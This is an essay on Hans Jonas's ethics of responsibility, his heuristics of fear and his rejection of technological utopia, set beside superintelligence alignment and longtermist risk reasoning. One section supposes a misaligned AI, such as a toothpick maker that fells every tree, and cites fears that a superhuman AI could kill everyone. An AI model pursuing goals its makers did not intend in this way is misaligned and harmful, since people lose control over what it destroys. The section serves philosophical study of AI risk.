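# Hans Jonas's Critique of Baconian Utopia and the Goal of Aligned Superintelligence

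## Who was Hans Jonas, and why is he read beside plans for superintelligence?

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher. He argued that modern technology had outgrown inherited moral rules, and that humanity therefore needed a new ethics of responsibility for the distant future. His best-known book came out in German in 1979 as *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* and in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He wrote it with nuclear war, ecological damage and genetic engineering in mind. A few writers have since applied his argument to artificial intelligence, and at least one has applied it to superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds human ability in practically all intellectual work.

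### Life and books

Jonas grew up in Mönchengladbach, in the Prussian Rhineland, and went to Freiburg in 1921 to study philosophy under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger. He followed Heidegger to Marburg in 1923 and became a lifelong friend of Hannah Arendt, a fellow student there. In 1928 he received his doctorate with a dissertation on Gnosticism, a religious current of late antiquity that split reality between light and darkness. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *JONAS, Hans*, he left Germany after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. He went first to London and in 1934 to Jerusalem, and he served in the British army from 1940 to 1945. That year he learned that the Nazis had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. He fought again in Israel's war of 1948 and moved to Canada in 1949. From 1955 until he retired in 1976 he taught at the New School for Social Research in New York, where,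 according to The New School's *Hans Jonas*, he lectured mostly on religion and philosophy.

Two of these experiences shaped the philosophy. In a passage of his memoirs quoted in VoegelinView's *The Coherence of Biography and Philosophy*, Jonas called Heidegger's turn to Nazism "the bankrupting of philosophical thought". In the army, far from any library, he began to think about living things. His wife Lore sent him Darwin, and the long letters on biology he sent back grew into *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). There he argued that even the simplest organism works to keep itself in existence and so treats its own life as worth having. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, explains that this gives the later ethics a firmer basis for duty than human preference, because if living beings value their existence whether or not any human notices, then value belongs to nature itself. Jonas thought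 this work on biology was his main achievement and told readers to start there.

### Ethics when human power was small

Jonas's ethics starts from the claim that all earlier ethics shared three unstated assumptions. He first argued this in *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), an address to scholars of religion in Los Angeles in September 1972. The assumptions were that the human condition is permanently fixed, that anyone can readily work out from this what is good for human beings, and that human action, and therefore responsibility, extends only a short way.

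Jonas's main example is a choral ode from Sophocles' *Antigone*, in which the chorus marvels at what man can do. He crosses the winter sea, wears away the Earth with his ploughs, snares birds and fish, tames the horse and the bull, and finds a remedy for everything except death. Jonas heard anxiety under the praise. Man in the ode is daring because he is small. The Earth is "deathless" and "unwearied" however often he ploughs her, and the sea does not run out of fish. He can shape only the city, a walled-off space with laws of his own making, and even there luck and folly undo his designs, so the human condition changes little over the centuries. Because nature looked after itself, people needed cleverness to deal with it and morality only for dealing with one another.

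From this picture Jonas concluded that in older moral codes, work on the non-human world, apart from medicine, raised no moral question because it did no lasting harm. Nobody thought of human nature as something a craftsman might remodel. The good or evil of an act lay close to it in place and time. Jonas observed that in familiar maxims, from "Love thy neighbor as thyself" to Kant's ban on treating people merely as means, the person who acts and the person affected share a present. People therefore needed only modest knowledge to act morally. Kant held that ordinary intelligence, without help from science, is enough to know one's duty, and people did not blame anyone for the remote, unintended results of a well-meant and well-considered act.

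This is a broad claim about more than two thousand years of moral thought, and one ode is not enough evidence for it. Jonas qualified it a little, granting that Aristotle asked for much more experience and judgement than Kant did. He also recognized that some older doctrines had looked to the future, and *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which devotes its opening chapter to the address's argument, includes a section on earlier forms of "future-oriented" ethics. But his case can survive some exceptions, because it needs only the narrower point, which is hard to dispute, that nobody framed the inherited rules for agents who could wreck the living world or redesign their own species.

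### What modern technology changed

Jonas thought the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* would have to describe human power differently now, first because the scale of that power had changed. People learned from damage they had already done that they could injure nature, and he said the shock gave rise to the science of ecology. That power made human beings responsible for the whole biosphere. He left open whether they owe this duty only to future people, who need a habitable planet, or also to nature for its own sake.

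He then added that some effects of technology are irreversible, which is serious because they are so large. The effects also accumulate, so each new act takes place in a world that earlier acts have altered. Overfishing is not his example, but it shows the pattern: each season's catch leaves fewer fish for the next, until fishing has used up the stock it depended on. Past experience is a poor guide to such a process because its later stages have no precedent. In a passage from the book, quoted in TheCollector's essay on Jonas and AI, he compared technology with evolution, which limits the risk by moving in innumerable tiny steps. Modern technology loses that protection because it compresses those steps into "a few colossal ones".

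The fourth change, on which the rest of his ethics depends most, concerns foresight. Jonas reasoned that if our acts reach further, we have a duty to know more about their consequences, since ignorance is no longer an excuse. Yet our ability to predict lags behind the technical knowledge that gives us the power to act. Because we cannot fully meet the duty to know, part of that duty is admitting what we do not know. Ignorance of the ultimate consequences then becomes a reason for restraint, "as the second best to the possession of wisdom itself". *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of the English edition in the Claremont Review of Books, makes the stronger claim that power grows exponentially while the capacity to assess its results tends to shrink.

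Jonas asserted this lag without measuring it. One could object that science improves forecasts along with machines. His best reply is probably his point about accumulation. Forecasts rely on past cases, and a technology that keeps changing the world it operates in keeps producing unprecedented situations. This reply is stronger for technologies that have no close precedent themselves.

The assumption of a fixed human condition also no longer held, because technology was now being applied to human beings. Jonas discussed research on ageing that might extend the lifespan indefinitely, the control of behaviour by drugs or electrodes in the brain, and the genetic redesign of future people. Each was something its supporters wanted, rather than an accident or side effect.

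Jonas thought that people once used technology to meet definite needs and then stopped, but now treat its endless advance as humanity's calling. Each success brings rewards and new problems, and both lead people to pursue more of it. The German preface opens with an image of Prometheus, finally unbound, who gets unheard-of powers from science and a restless drive from the economy, and who needs an ethics of voluntary restraint to keep him from bringing disaster on mankind. Gabriel (2018) reproduces the passage for students in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*, and Theis (2019) interprets Prometheus here as technology itself. Jonas looked for remedies in public policy more than in private virtue because he saw technology since the late eighteenth century as dynamic and collective.

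Jonas drew two conclusions from this. One was his imperative of responsibility, the rule that the effects of our actions must be compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. The other was that we should reject utopia, by which he meant a final transformation of the human condition, whether people plan it or drift into it.

He did not claim in 1972 to have proved either. "And here is where I get stuck," he told his audience. Through the science that gave them this power, people had also come to see nature, and then themselves, as neutral matter, which eroded the basis for saying what the power was for. "We need wisdom most when we believe in it least," he said. Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* reports that Jonas traced the problem to Descartes, who moved all purpose and value out of nature and into the mind. In his 1979 book, Jonas tried to solve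 it by returning to his biology. He argued that purpose already exists in living things, and that human beings, who can destroy them, can also recognise that they have a claim on human care.

### Superintelligence, alignment and the puzzle

Definitions of superintelligence vary in breadth. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, define it as a system that greatly surpasses human beings in emotional and practical intelligence as well as cognitive. A narrower, cognitive definition is enough here, since a system that outdid people at nearly all intellectual work could plan, invent and persuade better than those who built it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question of how anyone could control such a system its usual name, the control problem.

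The most discussed answer is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims or values that its makers, its users or humanity intend. Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, illustrates how this can fail with a machine built to produce toothpicks, which fells every tree on Earth to make them. Although nobody wanted this, its instructions did not forbid it. He first defines alignment by the goals of a system's creators, then asks how to align a superior intelligence with something broader, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or a sympathy for sentient beings in general. A system that faithfully served a tyrant would count as aligned in the first sense but would be a catastrophe in the second. The plans that invite comparison with Jonas mostly aim for the broader kind of alignment, in which a superintelligence would carry out human values.

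Henriques wrote his paper about Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In a 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky argued that if anyone built a superhuman AI under conditions like the present ones, the most likely result would be the death of everyone on Earth. He thought that a laboratory might cross the threshold without its researchers noticing. He estimated that making such a system safe could reasonably take thirty years or more, and argued that people would get no second attempt because a first failure would kill everyone.

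This looks similar to the 1972 address. In both, capability arrives before the knowledge needed to govern it, the harm is total, and experience cannot help. The comparison is an inference, and it is imperfect in at least two ways. Jonas worried mostly about the slow build-up of countless acts that each looked harmless at the start, whereas Yudkowsky feared a single event. Also, none of the technologies Jonas listed had aims of its own. His Prometheus was a figure of speech for human beings and their economy, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that no human being held. If anything, the second difference makes foresight harder, which gives someone who reasons as Jonas did more cause for worry.

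But Yudkowsky did not rule out superintelligence. He thought people could in principle build an AI that cared about sentient life, but that nobody yet knew how, and he objected to trying unprepared. Many people who fear superintelligence hold a similar view, including some who run leading AI companies. Henriques notes that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who think this way fear that the machine will be built badly, but believe it could do great good if that is avoided.

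Jonas seems to share the fear of superintelligence but reject the hope placed in an aligned one, because he worried about technologies even when they work. In discussing research to extend life, he supposed that it succeeded. He reasoned that a world that abolished death would also have to abolish birth, and would lose the young, who see everything for the first time. The research might therefore harm humanity by achieving exactly what well-meaning scientists had promised. He said that he was raising a question and not passing judgement, though he admitted to a "noticeable bias". By the same reasoning, showing that a superintelligence would do what people want settles less than the advocates of alignment suppose, since one would still have to ask what human life would be like with it. It is much less clear whether Jonas's principles support a flat refusal to build it or only require people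 to ask that question first.

Jonas died on 5 February 1993, two decades before Bostrom named the control problem, and he never wrote about superintelligence. Few scholars have applied his work to it. Henriques defends Yudkowsky using Jonas's heuristics of fear, a method that gives the bad forecast more weight than the good one, and concludes that society should hold back new technologies until it has enough data to dismiss the bad forecasts about them. Ngono (2024) asks instead whether an AI could itself bear responsibility in Jonas's sense, and argues that it could not and that the success of AI only increases the responsibility of human beings. Anyone who says what Jonas would have thought of an aligned superintelligence is therefore extrapolating, chiefly from what he wrote about ecology, ageing, behaviour control and the genetic redesign of human beings.

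## What does the imperative of responsibility demand?

Jonas worded the imperative of responsibility in four ways in his 1972 address, published in 1973, and kept all four in his book.

- Act in such a way that the results are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".
- Put negatively, do nothing that is "destructive of the future possibility of such life".
- Put simply, "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth".
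- Put most generally, "include the future wholeness of Man among the objects of your will" when you choose in the present.

Jonas offered these as versions of one command, but their requirements differ slightly. "Indefinite continuation" leaves out the word "genuine", so a humanity that survived forever without freedom would satisfy that wording but violate the others. "Wholeness" seems to require more than the rest, and Jonas did not explain how to measure it. The positive wording, about the permanence of genuine human life, is the most useful because it names both things he wanted to protect, the existence of human beings and the genuineness of their life. Every version mainly sets a limit on what people may destroy, and Jonas left them to decide how to live within it.

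### Kant's test and Jonas's

Jonas compared his rule with Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on maxims, or personal rules of action, that they could will as universal law. One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and he could not borrow money this way, so he cannot consistently will that everyone follow his maxim. Jonas stressed that this is a test of logic, in which a maxim fails because it contradicts itself and not because it is morally disapproved of.

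Jonas argued that human extinction passes the test of logical consistency. One can think without contradiction that humanity will end, or that people now living will gain their happiness by making later generations miserable or preventing them from existing. Sacrificing living people for later ones is equally consistent. The only difference is that humanity continues in the second case, and logic does not require that it continue.

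Jonas therefore proposed a different kind of consistency, between the effects of human actions and the continued existence of human agents. Kant's borrower imagines everyone adopting his maxim, though nobody expects that to happen. Jonas was thinking of whole societies, whose combined acts actually affect everyone, as the burning of fossil fuels does. He also gave the rule a time horizon, which Kant's test lacks, because the effects that count lie in a real future that people can partly predict.

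Jonas's rule is harder to apply than Kant's, which a person can apply alone in a moment. A government applying Jonas's rule has to look decades or centuries ahead, using forecasts that he distrusted. He meant the heuristics of fear to deal with this difficulty.

A defender of Kant could reply that Kant also told people to treat humanity always as an end, which forbids them to ruin the world later persons will live in. But this works only if there will be later persons. If humanity ends, there are none whose dignity could have been violated. *On the Outcry of Mute Things* (Tiarsmith, 2013) finds the same gap in John Rawls's theory, which derives principles of justice from what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. The theory covers how much each generation should save for the next, but Tiarsmith argues that it leads to a paradox. A generation wrongs its successors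 if it leaves them a depleted world, but not if it depletes the world so thoroughly that it has no successors. A duty to treat future people well depends on a duty to ensure that there are future people, and Jonas tried to establish that second duty.

### What has to survive

Earlier moral thinkers could take the presence of human beings for granted and ask only how they should behave. Jonas thought people must now secure this presence, because without it nobody would have duties at all. He described what has to survive as "the existence of mere candidates for a moral order". Human beings are such candidates as long as they are able to act responsibly, whether or not they do.

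This helps explain Jonas's most startling claim in the address, that humanity ought to continue "even with a persistent preponderance of unhappiness over happiness", and even if immorality outweighed morality. So the duty cannot be to maximise happiness or virtue. On Jonas's view, a generation keeps the imperative if it hands on a poor and troubled world in which people remain free and can answer for what they do, but breaks it if it hands on a comfortable world whose people have lost that capacity, however content they are.

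Jonas gave a reason for this in a passage of the book that *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) quotes. He thought happiness was too uncertain a concept to be the measure of what people owe the future. Strictly speaking, he wrote, people are responsible to "the Idea of Man" and not to future individuals. Their duty is to make sure that this idea continues to have living examples, who must be able to look beyond their own interests.

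Jonas thought suffering mattered, and he said that the old duties of justice, charity and honesty still hold between people in their everyday dealings. Misery severe enough to crush people's freedom would presumably also violate his requirement that human life be "genuine", although that is an inference from his terms. Short of that point, no amount of expected unhappiness cancels the duty to ensure that humanity continues. Many readers will find this hard to accept, and in 1972 Jonas did little to persuade them. He said only that the ultimate grounds of such a duty had to be metaphysical, that is, drawn from an account of what exists and why its existence matters.

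### From living things to a duty

Jonas admitted that he had no such account ready in 1972. Tiarsmith distinguishes three attempts in Jonas's writings to find one. In one, an essay on economics, Jonas starts from the fact that people reproduce as well as eat, and infers that an economy has a built-in duty to keep economic life possible for descendants. Tiarsmith answers with a variation on Robinson Crusoe in which twenty male sailors are stranded on an island. They could own land and trade with one another with no prospect of children, so care for descendants is not part of what makes an economy.

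The most ambitious attempt, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, begins by comparing existence with nothingness. Jonas argued that value can belong only to what exists, because nothingness can be neither good nor bad. He concluded that a world open to value is better than no world, even if bad things also occur in it. He then argued that a thing that is good in itself, rather than good because somebody wants it, ought to exist simply because of what it is. On this view, anyone who agrees that a thing is good in itself but still asks why it should exist has misunderstood what "good in itself" means.

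Jonas went back to his biology to find something that is good in itself. An organism stays alive only by constantly exchanging its material with its surroundings. Chernilo describes this exchange as a mixture of freedom and need, since the organism is free to change its matter but cannot stop doing so. Jonas found a purpose in this activity that no human being had put there.

Jonas distinguished having a purpose from serving one. A clock is for telling the time, but that purpose belongs to the clockmaker. A court is also a human invention, but its judges pursue justice themselves, so he counted the purpose as the court's own. He did not consider machines that pursue goals, and it is not clear whether he would have classed them with the clock or the court.

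Next, Jonas held that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, whatever one thinks of any particular purpose. He called this an axiom and did not claim to prove it. In its defense, he argued that someone who rejects all purposes, as in the doctrine of nirvana, makes freedom from purpose into a purpose, and so relies on what they reject.

So far Jonas had argued only that purposive beings ought to exist. He said this becomes a duty for an agent when such a being comes within the agent's power and the agent can recognise its claim to exist. Jonas thought, for example, that people had a duty to stop killing off the great whales. By his reasoning, they have no similar duty to rescue every species that loses out to its natural competitors, because human power is not the threat in those cases. Human beings come first among the things worth protecting because they can choose their own ends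 and because, as far as anyone knows, only they can take responsibility for other beings. Their power also makes them the greatest danger to purposive life, including their own.

Jonas thought people could see all this at a glance in a newborn child. The child is alive, cannot keep itself alive, and is in the power of the adults around it. He wrote that its mere breathing addresses an "ought" to them: "Look and you know." He then treated parental care as a model for responsibility in general.

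In a later lecture, Jonas gave a shorter argument. Human beings are the only beings known to be capable of responsibility. People recognise intuitively, he said, that this capacity has a special value, and whoever has it is bound to see that others will have it after them. Jonas conceded that this was not a proof. He also had no reason to consider what would follow if a machine could bear responsibility. The capacity might then outlast humanity, and this argument alone would not show that human beings had to survive. Ngono's claim that an AI cannot be responsible in Jonas's sense would therefore matter to the argument against extinction, as well as to the question of whom to blame when a machine does harm.

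### Can an "ought" follow from an "is"?

In the eighteenth century David Hume complained that writers on morals pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Many philosophers since have held that the step is never valid. Jonas seems to take it at least twice, first from the fact that organisms strive to live to the claim that their living is good, and then from an infant's need to an adult's duty.

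He replied that the ban depends on a prior assumption. If one first describes the world as empty of value, no value can be derived from that description. But the claim that the world is empty of value is itself metaphysical. Although it suits the methods of modern science, people may still reject it. According to *Responsibility to Others in the Future*, he gave the same kind of reply to critics who said that metaphysics yields no knowledge, since the view that only science yields knowledge is not a scientific result.

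This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Hume's point ends the discussion. But Jonas must still show that living nature contains value that binds other beings, and there he is less convincing. Chernilo reads him as holding that organisms value their own lives independently of human opinion. Even if they do, that alone gives humans no duty toward them. A tapeworm strives to live as any organism does, but few people think its host ought to spare it.

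Tiarsmith, drawing on the philosopher Vittorio Hösle, raises a related objection. A poisoner has purposes as much as a doctor does, so the existence of purposes cannot show which of them acts rightly. Tiarsmith suspects that the capacity for purpose has only instrumental value, as something that right action requires. Jonas could fairly answer that he was not trying to derive all of morality from biology. He admitted that particular purposes may be bad, and he needed only the conclusion that beings with purposes should continue to exist. That answer weakens the objection, but it also means that his case depends almost entirely on his axiom, which the nirvana argument does little to support. A tired man who wants to fall asleep wants his wanting to stop for a while, and someone could want all striving to end for good with no more contradiction.

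The appeal to the newborn has been no easier to defend. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel no responsibility toward a newborn, and that even one such person would mean Jonas's view is not universally valid. This is too strict, since a person can fail to notice a real duty. The more serious difficulty is that a newborn makes its claim by being present and helpless, which people who might live in five hundred years cannot do. Jonas knew this, which is why he needed the Idea of Man to extend the duty to them.

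Jonas does have defenders on the main point. Farrell (2010), in *Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, treats him as part of a revival of ethical theories based on purpose. Morris, in *Hans Jonas's Ethic of Responsibility*, holds that readers have not fully appreciated how he used biology to cross the gap between "is" and "ought".

Tiarsmith rejects all three of Jonas's foundations but still accepts the duty, which he doubts needs metaphysics. He points out that if an unforeseeable asteroid destroyed humanity, the loss would be as great, by the standard that humanity ought to exist, as if people had caused it, but nobody would have done wrong. Right and wrong apply only to human action, so the question is whether people may act in ways that would end humanity, which is an ordinary ethical question. He argues that anyone who considers a moral principle binding must also want to preserve the conditions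 for it, including the existence of people who can follow it. He is arguing against Jan Narveson, who thought the existence of future people was a matter of preference.

Jonas would probably not have been satisfied with this. A rule about how to treat people may not oblige anyone to ensure that people exist, just as a rule about keeping promises does not oblige anyone to make them. He also believed that a good which the human will creates cannot bind that will, because people can always change their minds. For this reason he looked for the duty in nature and kept to metaphysics, although he knew it was unfashionable.

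### Why extinction would be wrong

Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-run future for the better is a key moral priority. Its supporters agree with Jonas that human extinction would be a moral disaster, but their usual argument is based on expected value. Moreta Reyes (2025) sets it out in *La última frontera de la filosofía*, citing Bostrom's estimate of ten quadrillion future people if humanity survives. A billion people at a time, each living for a century, would reach that total in a billion years. On these figures, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much, on average, as saving a hundred million lives.

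Jonas did no multiplication of this sort. For him extinction would be wrong because it would remove from the world the only beings known to be capable of responsibility, and it would be equally wrong whether ten million or ten quadrillion people would otherwise have followed. If misery seemed likely to outweigh happiness forever, anyone who judged the future by its total welfare would have to conclude that extinction was better. Jonas's claim about lasting unhappiness rules that conclusion out. If the prospects were bright, the same person would have reason to make the future as populous and happy as possible, and to regret one that stayed modest. Jonas's rule gives no such reason, because it requires only that good lives remain possible. The contrast is sharpest with longtermists who add up welfare, since others need not be utilitarians and some may value human survival for its own sake.

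In practice, the two duties could sometimes require the same actions. Tiarsmith notes that in about three and a half billion years the Sun will be bright enough to boil the oceans. He suggests that a duty to keep humanity in existence might eventually require people to settle other planets, although Jonas himself writes of humanity "on earth".

Moreta Reyes wants to combine the two approaches. On his account, Jonas explains why people have a duty to the future, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit shows how to think about it. Parfit addressed a puzzle about identity. Suppose a society chooses between an energy policy that leads to climate catastrophe in two hundred years and one that avoids it. The choice changes who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually different people will be alive under each policy. Those who live through the catastrophe cannot say that the policy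 harmed them, because without it they would not have existed. Parfit proposed judging outcomes impersonally, so that one world can be worse than another regardless of who lives in it. Jonas also avoids the puzzle, because he directs the duty to the Idea of Man rather than to particular people.

The combination works up to this point, but Moreta Reyes also adopts Parfit's idea that we should compare total value. Jonas and Parfit conflict here, because on a total view a future with a lasting surplus of unhappiness would be worse than no future. Someone who accepts Jonas's reason for the duty cannot also accept total welfare as its measure.

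*The Threat of Extinction and the Value of Humanity* (2024), a paper for the annual meeting of the American Academy of Religion, rereads Jonas in light of AI to explain why people should resist extinction. It argues that his concern for future generations comes from a responsibility that includes the duty to pass that responsibility on, not from a wish to create happy people or from the value of humanity as a final end. The paper counts this as an advantage over recent analytic defences of concern for future generations, which give reasons that other considerations can easily override. It also doubts that Jonas can exclude questions about the quality of life altogether. If only existing things can have value, only existing things can be terrible, and a world of endless suffering might be worse than nothing. This is the best objection to the first step of his argument, that openness to good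 and bad is itself a good, because someone who thinks that some worlds are worse than nothing has no reason to accept that step.

Jonas and Bostrom would both consider an AI that killed everyone a catastrophe, so for superintelligence the disagreement matters more over the possible benefits. Anyone who adds up future welfare can weigh the chance of an enormous gain against the chance of extinction, and may accept some risk if the gain is large enough. Under Jonas's imperative, as he stated it, that gain counts for nothing, because a happier future does not fulfil the duty any better than an ordinary one in which human life remains genuine.

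## How does the heuristics of fear work as a rule for decisions?

Following the imperative of responsibility means acting now on forecasts about the distant future, and Jonas thought such forecasts were poor. He takes up this difficulty in "On Principles and Method", the second chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, where he gives fear two uses. He argues that people find out what they value by imagining its loss, and that when forecasts conflict, they should give the bad one more weight. A rule for choosing between forecasts needs much stronger support than a method of discovering values.

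### Discovering values by imagining their loss

"Heuristics" means a method of discovery. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," Jonas wrote, as quoted in Dinneen (2014), *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*. Jonas concluded that moral philosophers should consult people's fears before their wishes.

Jonas's 1972 address contains a good example, although he had not yet named the method. He asked whether schools should give drugs to children en masse to make them willing to learn. Even setting aside compulsion and side effects, he said, such a shortcut would take something from a person's dignity, because it bypasses the human way of dealing with a human problem. A parent who recoils from the idea discovers that she wants her child to come to care about learning, which she may never have needed to put into words.

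Moralists and lawyers usually test a known principle on a hard case. Jonas invented cases to find principles that nobody had yet stated. He held that these cases need only be possible. What the parent has learned remains true even if no school ever uses the drug.

Recoil can mislead. Many people recoiled from in vitro fertilisation when it was new, and far fewer do now. Jonas partly allowed for this, calling the heuristics of fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for the good, but surely not the last. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) points out that the imperative rests on Jonas's theory of being rather than on fear, which only helps people notice what is worth protecting according to that theory. This is a fair defence, but it means that when two people recoil from different things, they can settle who is right only by appealing to the theory, whose foundations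 are disputed.

### A duty to be afraid

Jonas said people have a duty to form an idea of the distant effects of their actions. He wanted a new science, a "comparative futurology", to work out what different courses of action might lead to. People also have a duty to let this idea move them. Dinneen quotes the contrast Jonas drew with Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who built his politics on the fear of violent death. That fear comes over people involuntarily, but nobody feels it for people who will live in three hundred years. Jonas therefore asked for "a spiritual sort of fear", which people have to cultivate in themselves.

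Jonas seems to have changed his mind on this. In his 1972 address, printed in 1973, he said that fear works for dangers near enough to affect us but fails for "the more distant prospects", which matter most. He thought only awe of the sacred could restrain people there, since awe does not depend on calculating harm or weaken when distant consequences are uncertain. He added that religion was no longer available to provide that restraint.

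The book partly answers the doubt. Jonas still thought that spontaneous fear fails when the harm is distant, so he made fear a duty. Giving priority to the bad forecast also keeps people from taking comfort in the thought that the harm might never happen. But a duty to cultivate fear can move only people who already care enough to take it up, and in the address Jonas had been looking for something to move the others. He seems to have recognized this limit. In a passage of the preface that Gabriel reproduces, he wrote that an ethics which protects the image of man as well as physical survival must go beyond prudence to reverence. So he still needed something like awe, and he hoped that the sight of what humanity might lose would awaken it.

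### Why the bad forecast comes first

In the German text, Jonas says that uncertainty about the future threatens to make the new ethics useless in practice, so the theory must include that uncertainty and draw a principle from it. He states the principle with some diffidence. "Primitively put", it is that people should give the prophecy of doom more of a hearing than the prophecy of salvation. His treatment of extinction shows that for the largest dangers he meant something close to a veto, and in the preface he wrote of giving the prophecy of doom "priority". The phrase "more of a hearing" is weaker, because it could still let a good forecast win if the evidence for it were strong enough.

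Jonas gave several reasons for heeding warnings. One is that a large intervention in a complicated system can go wrong in countless ways and right in only a few, and technology, unlike evolution, does not proceed by small steps. Another is that people are free to take the first step with a new technology, but the earlier steps tend to create pressure to take the later ones, so a warning should be heeded at the start, when the evidence for it is weakest.

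Both claims are about how technology usually develops, and a particular technology might not fit them. If people can introduce something slowly, one town at a time, and withdraw it when it does harm, the odds of a good outcome are better and the momentum is weaker. An engineer could accept both of Jonas's claims and conclude that she should design for small, reversible steps.

His next reason, which applies whatever the odds, is that people have a supreme duty to keep intact what Franzini Tibaldeo quotes him as calling "the heritage of a past evolution", meaning human beings with their capacity for freedom and responsibility. Jonas thought that humanity, unlike a gambler who starts with nothing, already has something of great value to lose, which it did not make and could not make again. He doubted that anyone was qualified to improve on it, and in the 1972 address he asked what standards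 and knowledge people would use to remake the species.

Jonas also tied the rule to his own time. He allowed that in some periods hope and daring should lead and fear should follow, but wrote of his own, "Ours is not one of them." He saw fear as a counterweight to excessive hope and warned against letting it paralyse action.

Jonas wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," in a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, and he thought it would be the height of injustice to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. He is right about the injustice, but if warnings can prevent the disasters they predict, it is hard to learn from experience which ones deserve attention. If a government abandons a technology and no disaster follows, the outcome won't show whether the warning prevented a disaster or was baseless.

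### What people may stake

Jonas's firmest rules come from a section on wagers. Every action is something of a bet, since nobody controls all its results, and almost every action affects other people. So nobody can avoid staking some of other people's interests. Jonas accepted this as long as it wasn't done frivolously, but he objected to staking all of their interests.

Jonas made an exception even to this rule. His example is a statesman who, in his country's worst hour, leads it into a war that may destroy it. Jonas thought this could be justified if the war was meant to prevent something even worse, because people can live without the highest good but not with the greatest evil. In a literal translation of the German passage that Gabriel reproduces, only averting the greatest evil, and not bringing about the greatest good, can in some circumstances justify the total staking of others'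 interests in their own interest.

This is a permission, which Jonas hedged with "can" and "in some circumstances". The statesman must be acting for the sake of the people whose interests he stakes, not for his own glory. Most importantly, no prize is large enough to bring a gamble under the exception. Jonas excluded the great ventures of technology from the exception because people undertake them to keep improving on what they have already achieved, and in the most ambitious cases to create a paradise on earth, rather than to save what exists or relieve what is unbearable.

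That last step is a claim about motives, and it does not hold for every technology. People looking for a vaccine during an epidemic are trying to relieve something unbearable, so by Jonas's own reasoning the ban would not cover their work, though it would still have to meet the other conditions. Whether the ban covers a dangerous venture therefore depends largely on whether its proponents can honestly describe it as a rescue, which is why some arguments for building an aligned superintelligence present it as an emergency measure.

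Jonas also held that people must never gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole", and the exception does not seem to override this limit. Dinneen quotes it as the axiom that justifies giving priority to the bad forecast. People may stake a nation to save it from something worse, but Jonas argued that they may never stake humanity, because those living now have no right to decide this for everyone who might come later. He was willing to discuss whether an individual has a right to suicide, but he denied that humanity has one.

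The axiom protects both the existence and the essence of humanity, but Jonas did not say what people should do if they could protect one only by risking the other. Someone could not use the axiom to choose between a small chance of extinction and the certain loss of human freedom, and the exception for averting the greatest evil would not help unless they knew which evil was greater.

### A choice with numbers

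A simple example shows how far this is from the usual way of weighing risks. Suppose a government must choose between two options.

- Option A gives a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, worth 0.
- Option B keeps the present, worth 1, for certain.

The standard method is to calculate the expected value of each option by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. For A this gives 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. For B it gives 1. Someone who maximises expected value therefore chooses A, and would do so at any chance of extinction below 99 per cent, because the expected value of A would still be above 1.

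Jonas forbids A because it risks the existence of humanity for an improvement, when the present would have continued safely without it. His answer would be the same if the good outcome were worth a million instead of 100, or if the chance of extinction were 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent. If the future worth 100 were one in which people were content but no longer free, he would reject it even with no risk of extinction.

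A defender of expected value could reasonably object that the example favours A by valuing extinction at 0, as if it were merely a disappointing outcome. If extinction counts as worse than −890, option B has the higher expected value. But the same method recommends A again once the risk falls far enough. With extinction at −1,000 and a risk of 1 per cent, A is worth 99 − 10 = 89. The same reversal happens with any finite value. An infinitely negative value avoids it, but makes every option with any chance of extinction infinitely bad. Since no real option is perfectly safe, the method would then rank them all as equal.

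Jonas's rule therefore works better for ruling out options than for scoring them. A government that followed it would first remove every option that puts humanity at stake and then compare the rest by whatever method it liked.

Jonas's position looks less eccentric when the gamble is repeated. If each generation takes an option like A, humanity has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten gambles and about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving fifty. Every generation would have a good argument for taking its own gamble if it ignored the later ones. A careful maximiser would take them into account and might stop at some point. Jonas worried that societies driven by technical success keep gambling.

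The example also assumes more information than Jonas thought anyone would have, since nobody knows that the chance is 10 per cent. Jonas has two arguments against A. Better science could weaken the first, that people do not know enough to take such risks. The second, that they have no right to take them, would still apply even if they knew the exact odds.

### Maximin and the precautionary principle

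Jonas's rule resembles maximin, the decision-theory rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, A's worst outcome is 0 and B's is 1, so B is also the maximin choice.

Maximin applies to every choice, however small the stakes. John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagined someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job he has to fly, and there is a very small chance that the plane will crash. Under maximin, he must take the bad job, because dying in a crash is the worst possible outcome of either choice. Jonas's rule does not require this, because by flying he risks his own life for his own benefit and does not endanger humanity.

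Maximin can also fail to guide people in the cases that worried Jonas most. If option B carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, both options would have extinction as their worst outcome, and maximin would rank them equally. Anyone who still thinks B is safer is relying on the probabilities, which maximin ignores.

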